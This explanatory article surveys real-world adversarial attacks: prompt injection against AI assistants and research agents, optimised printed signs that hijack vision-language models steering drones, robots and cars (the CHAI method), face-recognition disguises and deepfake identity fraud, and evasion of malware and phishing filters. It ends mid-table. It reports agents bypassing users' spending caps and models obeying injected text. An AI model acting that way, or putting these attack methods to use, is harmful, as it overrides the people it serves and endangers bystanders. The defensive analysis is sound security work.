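Prompt injection takes far less effort than keeping a car from detecting a stop sign. The attacker writes in ordinary language and needs no access to the model. The attacker doesn't have to be original either. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they collected.

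A single text can also reach many targets, because millions of people use the same few assistants, so an attack can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. If 10,000 people's assistants read an instruction that works 1% of the time, it works 100 times. That would be valuable to a company that wants recommendations. A thief who asks for $3 each time would get only $300, and only if all 100 assistants could make payments, which few can. This may explain why promotion has spread faster than theft.

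The attacker also benefits directly from the AI's answer. A job applicant gets an interview if the hidden sentence works and usually loses nothing if it fails. Someone who makes a car misread a sign gets no such reward. Google expects thieves to become more interested in these attacks as assistants grow more capable, and so more valuable to target, and as criminals use AI to automate their work.

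### Marking, limiting and asking

Defenders can try to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text by marking outside material clearly, training the model to rank its developer's and user's instructions above everything else, and running a classifier that removes suspicious passages. The low compliance that Khodayari and colleagues measured on structured pages suggests that such cues help. But they tested text that people had already put on the web, most of it crude. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to get around it, is a harder test.

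Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, ran such a test on agents that read many web pages and write a report. They simulated an attacker who wants the agent to recommend a particular product. In 3,520 runs in a closed test environment, ordinary prompt injection had almost no effect. They then planted pages that contained no instructions but introduced a made-up measure of product quality. The agent adopted the measure, and the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports.

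A detector that looks for instructions fails here because the bait contains none. Telling the agent to verify claims lowered the attacker's success but made the reports less useful. Luo and colleagues proposed tagging information with its origin, which did not harm the reports, but they then defeated this defence by spreading the bait over several sites. Strictly speaking, this attack is no longer prompt injection, but it achieves the same result for a company that wants to be recommended. It also shows that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave the assistant vulnerable to false data.

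Asking the user for confirmation protects against unwanted actions, though not against bad advice. It can fail, as it did in SafeBreach's attack, where Gemini itself wrote the question, so whoever influenced Gemini could influence the question too. Displaying the question on a screen did not help a user who was not looking. A safer design would have ordinary software ask, in wording the model can't change, and accept only an answer to that question. People who confirm twenty harmless actions a day also tend to stop reading the requests.

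Limits on permissions work even when a planted instruction has fooled the model, because an assistant cannot unlock a door if it has no tool for doing so. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", quoted a notice from Google that Gemini could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. The notice did not list windows, and Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to open one.

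A spending limit must also be outside the model's control. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps. A cap that the bank enforces would be harder to bypass, but it would still let through a $3 payment for a fake licence key. Zscaler suspects that the thieves chose such small sums for that reason.

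Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an assistant that has read material from outside may not start other tools or apps without the user's approval. This would have kept the invitation from turning on Anna's lamp without her approval, whatever the invitation said. It would also interrupt many useful requests, such as asking an assistant to read an invitation and book a train to the meeting, so each product's maker has to decide how much convenience to give up.

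## Printed signs that give orders to robots and vehicles

An attacker can also print an instruction and put it in front of a camera. This attack targets vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Engineers have begun to use these models to plan what robots do, because the models handle unforeseen situations better than fixed rules do. For example, a drone that has to make an emergency landing can use one to pick the safer of two roofs from a picture. If someone has put a "Safe to land" sign on the less safe roof, the model may choose that one.

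### How a picture of a word becomes an order

The sign reader in an ordinary car sorts what it detects into a fixed list of signs. A printed "Safe to land" sign has no effect because it is not on the list. A vision-language model has no such list. Its image encoder converts the picture into numbers of the same kind that represent typed words, and the language model processes both together. Words in the scene can therefore influence the answer much as typed words do, and the model has the same difficulty determining whose instructions to follow as when it reads an email.

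Written words can even outweigh an object's appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading labels lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

A robot can't ignore all writing, because some of it matters. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that the words "turn right" may guide a car around a roadblock, advertise a car park or lure the car off a cliff. They tested a driving model on edited street photographs and found that it sometimes followed text it should have ignored and ignored text it should have followed. When they told it to drive ahead, it turned right because of a billboard. In another scene it drove on past a "Road Closed" sign.

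### How CHAI designs a sign

The best-known study of such signs is *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University. The study found that holding up a sign with a command on it often fails. In one test, a driving model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers changed only the sign's colours.

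They therefore automated the search for a sign that works. A second language model proposes short commands, and a program adds each one to several pictures and records whether the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. The second model receives these results and suggests better wording. This produces a short list of promising phrases. The program then tries random combinations of phrase and appearance, keeps the most successful and draws its next attempts from similar ones. It is looking for the sign π that maximises

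Σ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

where Iᵢ is a picture, g adds the sign to it, p is the operator's instruction, f is the target model and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. As with the stickers on stop signs, one design has to work for many views.

The method could in principle also optimise a sign's size and position, but Burbano and colleagues optimised only wording and colours to save queries. Wording mattered more than colour. On the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for signs with optimised colours and poor wording. Signs with both well-chosen words and optimised colours fooled it 72.75% of the time.

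The attack is black-box and query-based, but the researchers assumed that the attacker also knows the operator's instructions to the model. That is a strong assumption for a company's private system, though such instructions sometimes leak.

### Pictures, simulations and a small car

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. Both are now old. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer, first without a sign and then with one. The first three rows use pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

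| Task | What the model received | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | Simulated pictures | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone (CloudTrack) | Simulated pictures | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | Real street photographs with a digital sign | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | Photographs of printed signs | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
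| Small robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | Photographs of printed signs | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

The most widely quoted figures for landing and tracking differ slightly from those in the paper's tables. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing, and the paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking. The tables give 72.75% and 92% for GPT-4o on the pictures used to design the signs. The figure for driving, 81.8%, is the same everywhere.

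InternVL's results overstate the effect of the signs, because the model often gave the attacker's answer without one. On the driving task, it gave that answer 33.1% of the time without a sign and 51.3% with one. If the sign never changed an answer away from the attacker's, it changed about 27% of the answers that would otherwise have been different (51.3 − 33.1) / (100 − 33.1).

In the tests with the small car, a second robotic vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers scored the commands the models gave in response to photographs from the car's camera, so the rates count wrong commands, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

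In a separate flight simulation, the model chose where a drone landed. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a "Safe to land" sign.

Words seem to work better here than the optimised patterns that researchers have put on road signs. Burbano and colleagues also designed a pattern for the landing task, with full access to a third model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of wrong landings from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it only to 40%. A sign relies on the ability to read, which the makers of all these models want them to do well, rather than on quirks of a particular model.

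### Do newer models still obey?

Later tests suggest that the problem persists, but their methods vary too much to show a clear trend. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort toy fruit. They gave photographs of the table to three models and asked for a plan, but no arm carried out the plans. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. These rates are lower than CHAI's, probably in part because nobody had optimised the notes.

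Ordinary labels, such as one marking a default basket, never worked. Notes that imitated a message from an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. Giving the robot a more explicit sorting rule made both models easier to mislead, apparently because the note could then replace the rule.

Qwen obeyed the note in 5% of trials and mentioned but rejected it in about 19% (20.2% of the failed attacks). It therefore obeyed only about a fifth of the notes it mentioned. The same calculation gives 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention, and it did overlook most of the notes, but their own figures contradict their statement that it always complies when it mentions one.

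Chang and colleagues found that GPT-5 could read text in a picture but mostly left it out of its plans, even when the text was a useful warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed such text more often, including when it was harmful. Chang and colleagues also successfully repeated CHAI's rooftop attack on a Qwen model.

GPT-5's apparent resistance may not hold against a determined attacker. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes an attack on software agents that optimises text in images. It succeeded in more than 47% of trials on GPT-5.5, even though the user's request was unrelated to the attacker's. The attack was not tested on robots, but a robot that used the same model would read images in the same way.

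The most recent results come from *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), in which three GPT-6-generation models controlled a robot arm, mostly in simulation. Prompt injection succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. These figures are not specific to printed signs, and the test was probably small, since they match 9 or 10 successes out of 11. Across all the kinds of attack in the study, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort.

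### Signs that only waste time

A sign can delay a model's response even if the model doesn't follow the sign's instructions. A model produces its answer piece by piece, so an answer five times as long takes roughly five times as long to produce. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for readable text that makes a model reason at length about a simple road scene. The best digital version slowed the response by a factor of 6.96, and the best printed version by a factor of 4.74.

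If a model normally takes one second to decide, a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres in that time. It travels 64 metres if the decision takes 4.74 seconds. A maker could reduce the danger by cutting off long answers and having simpler software slow the car whenever the model is late. However, an attacker could then use a sign to hold up traffic.

### Are cars on the road at risk?

Ismail writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing self-driving cars yet, but also that a sign can make the AI override a car's redundant safety measures. The experiments don't support the second claim. The driving tests used camera pictures and a model, with no radar or separate braking system that could have overruled the model. They show that a sign can outweigh the model's reasoning about pedestrians. Radar or LiDAR could still make the car brake, as they could with a stickered stop sign.

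Distance is another obstacle. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, got printed text to work in 80% to 98% of trials on a ground vehicle with a camera, depending on the model. But in their outdoor simulation, success with GPT-4o fell from 84% when the object carrying the text filled 5% of the picture to 8% when it filled 3%. A car's camera that covers 90 degrees from side to side, with a 16:9 picture, takes in an area of about 2.25d² square metres at a distance of d metres. A one-square-metre poster fills 5% of that picture when

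1 / (2.25d²) = 0.05

which gives a distance of about 3 metres. With a 30-degree lens it is about 11 metres. At 30 mph, the car would cover either distance in less than a second. Sharper pictures and newer models should extend the range, and a hovering drone or a slow delivery robot gives the sign much more time.

It is also unclear how many commercial vehicles use a model that printed signs could influence. Ling and colleagues write that these models are still too slow for safety-critical control, and that cars mostly use them for support, such as describing a scene. This may be changing. *ReasonBreak* (2026) points to NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a family of driving models that reason step by step and predict the car's path. Because carmakers' software is closed, outsiders can't easily tell which cars on sale let such a model influence steering or braking, or what can overrule it.

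Some drones and robots may be exposed sooner, because their owners can add a model themselves. A machine assembled this way has only the safety layers its owner included. Burbano and colleagues chose off-the-shelf models partly because some commercial drone controllers accept them. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), a general-purpose model steered a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that anyone can buy. The robot completed some routes but could turn too early and wedge its rear in a doorway.

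None of these studies attacked a vehicle, delivery robot or drone running its maker's own software. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists some other prompt injection attacks as tested only in simulation, while a planted backdoor and sensor interference have been tested on real robots.

### What can overrule the model

In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, covering all the text in a picture before the model received it stopped every attack. But it would also hide the label on a medicine bottle or a "Road Closed" sign. Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene has the same drawback and was less reliable, since GPT-4o still obeyed the printed orders 6.7% of the time.

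Chang and colleagues propose calling the model three times, first to list any text in the scene, then to judge whether it is a legitimate warning, and finally to make the plan. With this method, models followed misleading text only 2.46% of the time on average, and most still followed more than 95% of the helpful text. But the extra calls take time, which a moving car may not have. Accepting instructions only from known people might work at home, but a car on a public street has to obey road workers it has never encountered.

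As with software assistants, it is safer to limit what the model can do. Separate software could reject any path that crosses a pedestrian, or any landing site where a depth sensor detects obstacles, whatever reason the model gives. Such checks work well against collisions but don't catch wrong decisions that are physically safe. In the tracking test, a sign on an ordinary car made the drone's model identify it as the missing police car. A collision check wouldn't stop the drone from following that car, because the drone isn't about to hit anything.

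A printed sign would be a practical weapon only against a product that uses a model to read the scene and moves according to the model's output. The sign would have to stay legible long enough for the model to act on it, and it would have to cause a harm that the product's other safety layers don't check for. The attacker would also need a way to test signs beforehand, for instance by using a public model that the product relies on or by buying the product himself. Search drones could plausibly meet these conditions before cars do. They can hover over a scene, and someone hiding from a drone has a reason to mislead it.

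## Disguises and fake video against face recognition

Phones, banks and airports use face recognition to check that people are who they claim to be. The software converts a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, called a template. Developers train it so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not. As Kim, Paik and colleagues explain in *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), recent systems scale every template to length 1 and compare two of them, x and y, by their cosine similarity:

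s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

Identical templates score 1, and templates with nothing in common score about 0. The squared distance between two templates with score s is 2 − 2s, so a higher score means a shorter distance. The system accepts the two pictures as showing the same person if the score exceeds a threshold.

Operators choose the threshold by its false match rate, the share of strangers the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of one in a thousand, a thief who tried his own face against 1,000 stolen identity cards could expect about one match. High-security systems aim for one in a million, but a stricter threshold also rejects more genuine users.

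An attacker may want to avoid recognition (dodging) or to pass as a particular person (impersonation). Dodging is useful against a surveillance camera, but it won't open a door that unlocks only for recognised faces. An impersonator often also has to defeat a liveness check, which is software that judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. An active check asks the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive check only analyses the images.

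### A 22-cent pair of glasses

The best-known disguise is a pair of glasses with a colourful pattern on the frames, which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues presented in *Accessorize to a Crime* in October 2016. They optimised the pattern in much the same way as the stop-sign stickers, favouring smooth patches of colour. They printed the frames on an ordinary inkjet printer for about $0.22 and stuck them onto real glasses. The frames covered about 6% of the picture.

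Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from the camera. They had full knowledge of the two models they attacked, which picked the likeliest person from a list of 10 or 143 people. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the pictures, although one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the models. Impersonation depended heavily on the target, whom the team chose at random:

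| Person imitated | People the model knew | Success | Success when the model also had to be confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| A fellow researcher | 10 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Clive Owen | 10 | 16.1% | 0% |
| John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Colin Powell | 143 | 16.2% | 0% |
| Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The last column applies a confidence threshold of 85% or 90%, which genuine users passed about 92% of the time. The threshold completely stopped two of the six impersonations. A thief who wants one particular person's account could easily fail every time as well.

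Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its internals. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. But they added the glasses to digital pictures instead of having people wear them.

### Disguises against products on sale

Researchers have since tested disguises on commercial products. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes 3D-printed pieces worn on the face, which the researchers tried on two popular phones and two door-entry systems. In one demonstration, the wearer unlocked a phone by impersonating its owner and got past the phone's anti-spoofing check.

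In a more recent test, *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) used three open models to design patterns, then displayed them on a smartphone instead of printing them. Five volunteers held the phone near their mouths. A commercial face-recognition camera failed to identify them in 56% of trials with one version of the pattern and 48% with another. With three earlier patterns displayed the same way, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials. A blank screen or a random pattern had no such effect.

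The protocol implies 125 trials for each method, but every rate is a multiple of 4%, so the rates may come from only 25 trials. In that case, the two new versions differ by two trials. The team didn't test impersonation or the camera maker's own defences. A person holding a glowing phone over their mouth is also easy to spot, though perhaps not at an unattended door.

Dodging matters more to people who want to avoid surveillance. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted optimised stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. Ten open models recognised the unpainted faces with an average accuracy of 99.5%. The best pattern lowered this to 80.2%, and a random one lowered it to 94.9%. Five of the models stayed above 90% even with the best pattern. In simulation, that pattern had lowered average accuracy to 26.2%, so the paint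 was much less effective on real faces.

Several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones with their faces painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use a strict matching threshold. This is plausible, because a strict threshold makes it harder to impersonate someone but easier to avoid being recognized. The researchers also concede that covering the face is usually a simpler and more effective way to stay anonymous.

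There is less evidence that other recent disguises work. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues printed a grey patch for the forehead and filmed ten people wearing it. The model they had used to design the patch misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames, but they tested no commercial system. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an optical illusion, set up between the face and the camera, that fooled five open-source models.

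The strongest recent impersonation result used generated pictures instead of a disguise. Kim and colleagues submitted 100 chosen faces to Amazon's Rekognition service and recorded the confidence score for each as a match to an enrolled person. Each score indicates how close the person's unknown template is to a known point, and 100 scores are enough to estimate where the template lies. They then generated a picture to fit the estimate. On a standard set of photographs, Rekognition accepted 92.8% of these pictures at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The attacker needs no photograph of the victim, but the service must reveal its scores, and the attacker still has to get the picture past the camera and any liveness check.

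### Giving the system the right face

Fraudsters usually have a photograph of the victim from the stolen identity document, so they show the system that face instead of a misleading pattern. In a presentation attack, they hold a mask, a photograph or a screen in front of the camera. In an injection attack, according to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, software replaces the camera's live feed with a prepared video, which the app receives as if the camera had filmed it.

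Presentation attacks can be crude. In Wenzhou, China, local government employees wore printed masks of absent colleagues to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025).

Fraudsters used an injection attack in a large tax fraud in Shanghai. Two men had been operating since 2018, and prosecutors announced the case in January 2021. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the suspects used an app to animate illegally obtained photographs, so that the faces appeared to nod, blink and open their mouths. They then played the videos to the tax platform through a phone whose camera they had hijacked. The group issued fake tax invoices worth 500 million yuan ($76.2 million).

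A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) describes the case as an "adversarial attack" with losses of over $77 million. The figure is probably misleading, because it appears to be the face value of the invoices rather than money taken. The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021) reports that the group itself took "millions of yuan".

### Forty-seven bank accounts

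In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. It also ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that he got some of the identity documents by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking would-be tenants for copies. Criminals then used the accounts for other frauds, including calls from people pretending to be a bank's helpdesk.

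The bank's app compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. For some applications, the man submitted a selfie that blended his own face with the one on the document. The arithmetic of templates shows why a blend can pass. Suppose that his template a and the victim's template b have a similarity of 0. The template halfway between them, scaled back to length 1, is (a + b)/√2, and its similarity to each of the two is

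1/√2 ≈ 0.71

In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, estimated templates with an average similarity of only 0.64 to the target passed a roughly one-in-a-million threshold more than 97% of the time. A good blend of two people's pictures can therefore match both of them, though real scores will vary because blending the pictures does not blend their templates exactly.

A visible mismatch exposed the scheme. Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports that the bank began investigating in May 2025, after finding an account with a woman's passport and a man's selfie. According to NL Times, the defendant told the court that he had answered a TikTok post offering easy work and had been paid in cryptocurrency for pictures of his face. If that is true, other people were already doing part of the work.

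### Blinking videos and a brief glitch

Police in Ahmedabad, India, arrested four people in April 2026 over a presentation attack on Aadhaar, the national identity system. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that the gang used Google's and Meta's AI services to turn photographs of victims into videos of them blinking. They allegedly showed these videos on a screen to official verification equipment and changed the phone numbers linked to the victims' identities, so that they received the victims' security codes. They used the codes to open bank accounts and take out loans.

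Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports that the gang usually took loans of 25,000 to 50,000 rupees and made 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year, which would be 20 to 60 loans a year. Investigators also found that some equipment operators had helped for a commission, so the face check was not the only weak point.

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to pose as 30 people during live video checks. He wanted digital certificates, which let the holder sign legal documents online. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a custom lighting rig that imitated the security features of genuine documents, and more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. The face-swapping software failed for a moment, and the camera picked up his real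 face. The article doesn't give the number of successful attempts.

### Why fraudsters chose fake faces

None of these fraudsters needed to find an error in a recognition model. Patterns optimised to fool one model often fail on others, and *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, calls this a central challenge against unknown commercial systems. A convincing copy of the victim's face should work on any system that recognises the victim, and a more accurate system may accept it more reliably. It can also satisfy a human reviewer, who would not be fooled by patterned glasses.

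The tools are also ready-made. The Indian gang used consumer AI services, and the man in Amsterdam had asked ChatGPT how to get round banks' identity checks. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes a case study that MITRE ATLAS published in December 2025. Testers at iProov, a biometrics company, used widely available face-swapping and virtual-camera software to pass mobile identity checks in a test environment. iProov sells protection against such attacks, but the criminal cases support its claim that they are practical.

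A remote fraudster can try again after a failure, whereas someone who fails at a guarded door may have to explain the glasses. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness products against presentation attacks, and only four kept the share of attacks they let through within its limit. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive product let through 1.7%. If a fraudster made 38 independent attempts against that product, as many as the Spanish suspect allegedly made, the chance of at least one success would be

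1 − 0.983³⁸ ≈ 48%

A bank can reduce fraud by limiting each customer's attempts at a face check, but a fraudster with 30 identities and hundreds of phone lines may look like many different customers. The fraudster can make money from each successful impersonation, through an account, a loan or an invoice, but not from merely avoiding recognition. There is no well-documented public case of a criminal wearing a pattern optimised to defeat face recognition, though a camera that fails to recognise someone would leave little evidence of why.

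### Checking the camera as well as the face

Camera authentication could make injection much harder. The phone's hardware would sign the video with a secret key as it leaves the camera, and the bank's server would reject any video without a valid signature. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues for combining cryptographic protection with software that detects injected video, instead of relying on liveness checks alone. But a bank that required signatures would have to turn away customers whose phones or browsers couldn't provide them.

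A signature would not have stopped the Indian gang, because a genuine camera filmed their screen. Stopping this kind of attack requires better liveness checks, such as ones that look for the flatness of a display or ask for an unpredictable movement. A prepared video can't follow an unexpected request, but software that swaps faces in real time may be able to. Stricter checks also inconvenience real users. One active product in the American test let no attacks through but rejected about 6% of real users, and another took 23 seconds on average.

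Banks could also compare new customers with one another. If the man in Amsterdam blended his face equally with those of two unrelated victims, the two blends would have a similarity of about 0.5, far above the 0 expected for two strangers. But even at a false match rate of one in a million, a bank with a million customers would get about one false match per new applicant. Staff would need other clues, such as a shared device, to decide which matches to investigate.

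Some protections don't depend on face recognition. In the Indian case, the gang changed the linked phone number without the victim receiving a code, according to NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted*. Sending a message to the old number and delaying the change by a day would have given many victims time to object, however convincing the video was.

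## Evading malware, spam and phishing filters

Criminals steal many passwords through phishing, in which they build a fake copy of a company's website and lure people to it. Browsers, mail servers and antivirus programs have filters to block such pages, along with spam and malware (software written to do harm). Many of these filters now contain machine-learned models, and people try to get past them every day to make money. If criminals used the optimisation methods from research papers anywhere, they would probably use them against these filters.

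### How a filter reaches a score

A filter first converts a file, message or web page into a list of measurements, called features. The antivirus product Cylance, for example, described each program by 7,000 numbers, based on details such as its date stamp and the pieces of text it contained. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), a neural network then reduced these numbers to a score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

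Some phishing detectors work from a picture of the page. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that a large security company uses. It measures how closely a page resembles the websites of well-known brands. If an unfamiliar page looks very much like PayPal's, the detector treats it as an imitation. If it looks like no known brand, the detector lets it through. Pages in between wait for review by human analysts, and users can still open them in the meantime. A phisher therefore only needs a page that falls in this middle range, but it must still look enough like PayPal's to fool a customer.

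### A changed program must still run

An attacker can brighten any pixel in a photograph and still have a photograph, but changing a few bytes of a program may make it crash, and malware that crashes is useless. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) distinguishes between feature-space attacks, which alter the list of numbers that represents a web page, and problem-space attacks, which alter the page itself. A feature-space attack may call for a combination of numbers that no working program or page could have.

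Attackers can often get round this by adding material instead of changing what is there. Suppose a mail filter adds points for suspicious features, subtracts points for reassuring ones, and blocks any message that scores above 5. A scam message scores 8, mostly because of its link. The spammer can't remove the link, since the scam depends on it. But if each word typical of business letters subtracts 0.2 points, he can add 16 of them:

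8 − 16 × 0.2 = 4.8

The message now gets through, and the link still works. A filter that never subtracted points would resist this trick, but it would also block more genuine mail, because reassuring features could not offset a suspicious one.

Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, used the same principle against Cylance in July 2019. Its researchers found that Cylance's model relied heavily on text inside a file, and that text typical of a certain computer game strongly raised the file's score. They copied text from the game into malicious files without changing how the files ran. The score of one password-stealing tool rose from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 88.54% of a set of 384 malicious files. The researchers also ran altered files on machines protected by Cylance, which did not block them.

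Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The difference may come from the choice of files. Even at 50%, a criminal with two or three malicious programs would have a good chance of getting at least one past the software.

Cylance released a patch within three days. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and trained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. It called the problem "fully remediated", but Skylight Cyber reported in September that the trick still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center also expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and advised makers of security products to keep using conventional detection methods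 alongside machine learning.

The researchers had nearly white-box access, because Cylance installed its model on customers' computers, where anyone with enough skill could reverse-engineer it. Even so, they did not compute gradients, which an attacker can use to find the small changes to an input that most affect a model's output. They wrote that they were not AI experts, and they found the weakness by reading the code and guessing. Neither they nor the CERT Coordination Center reported that criminals had used it.

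### What three companies' attackers did

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the gap between research and practice. The idea came out of a seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The paper, whose authors included staff of Meta and Norton, reports that a search of a public database of AI incidents found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. It then examines three cases.

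Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The upper layers stop attacks carried out in bulk, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. If each layer independently missed a third of the spam that reached it, about 1.2% would get through (⅓ to the fourth power). But the layers may not be independent, since a trick that beats one may well beat the next.

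Spammers also learn little from failed attempts, which makes query-based attacks difficult. Facebook combines the results of several layers and does not act immediately, so a spammer may not know which message led to detection or whether a model was involved.

The second case concerns a commercial phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, it was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to sort. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues call such failures "natural", meaning that they come from changes the developers could not predict. The team selected 100 of the other pages, and two researchers tried to work out what had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

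| Apparent trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have known these tricks for decades and can do all of them with an ordinary image editor.

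In the third case, a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution. The team that submitted first used 608 and came third. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge a black-box attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

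Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of the 88 covered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Half released their source code.

They drew four conclusions for researchers. Studies should describe what an attacker knows and wants in relation to the whole system, since fooling a model does not by itself earn an attacker money. Studies should also count the cost of attacks and defences, including labour, and value defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are the most common. Companies and academics should work together more, for instance through rewards for reporting flaws. Researchers should publish their code and treat the mistakes others find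 in it as lessons.

The title overstates the evidence. The phishing case covers one company's detector for one month, and an optimised page might look just like a clumsy one. The researchers acknowledge on their last slide that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The case studies show that phishers could get pages past a modern detector without gradients, which is probably the more useful finding for anyone who runs a filter.

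### Half a million phishing pages

In August 2025, Ji, Lee and colleagues published a much larger test, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 real phishing pages that imitated 270 brands, retrained detectors from the research literature on a common set of brands, and ran the detectors on the pages. The table gives results for six detectors, using an updated collection of logos and screenshots. "Known brands" are the 110 that the detectors had learned.

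| Detector | Phishing caught, known brands | Phishing caught, all brands | Genuine pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
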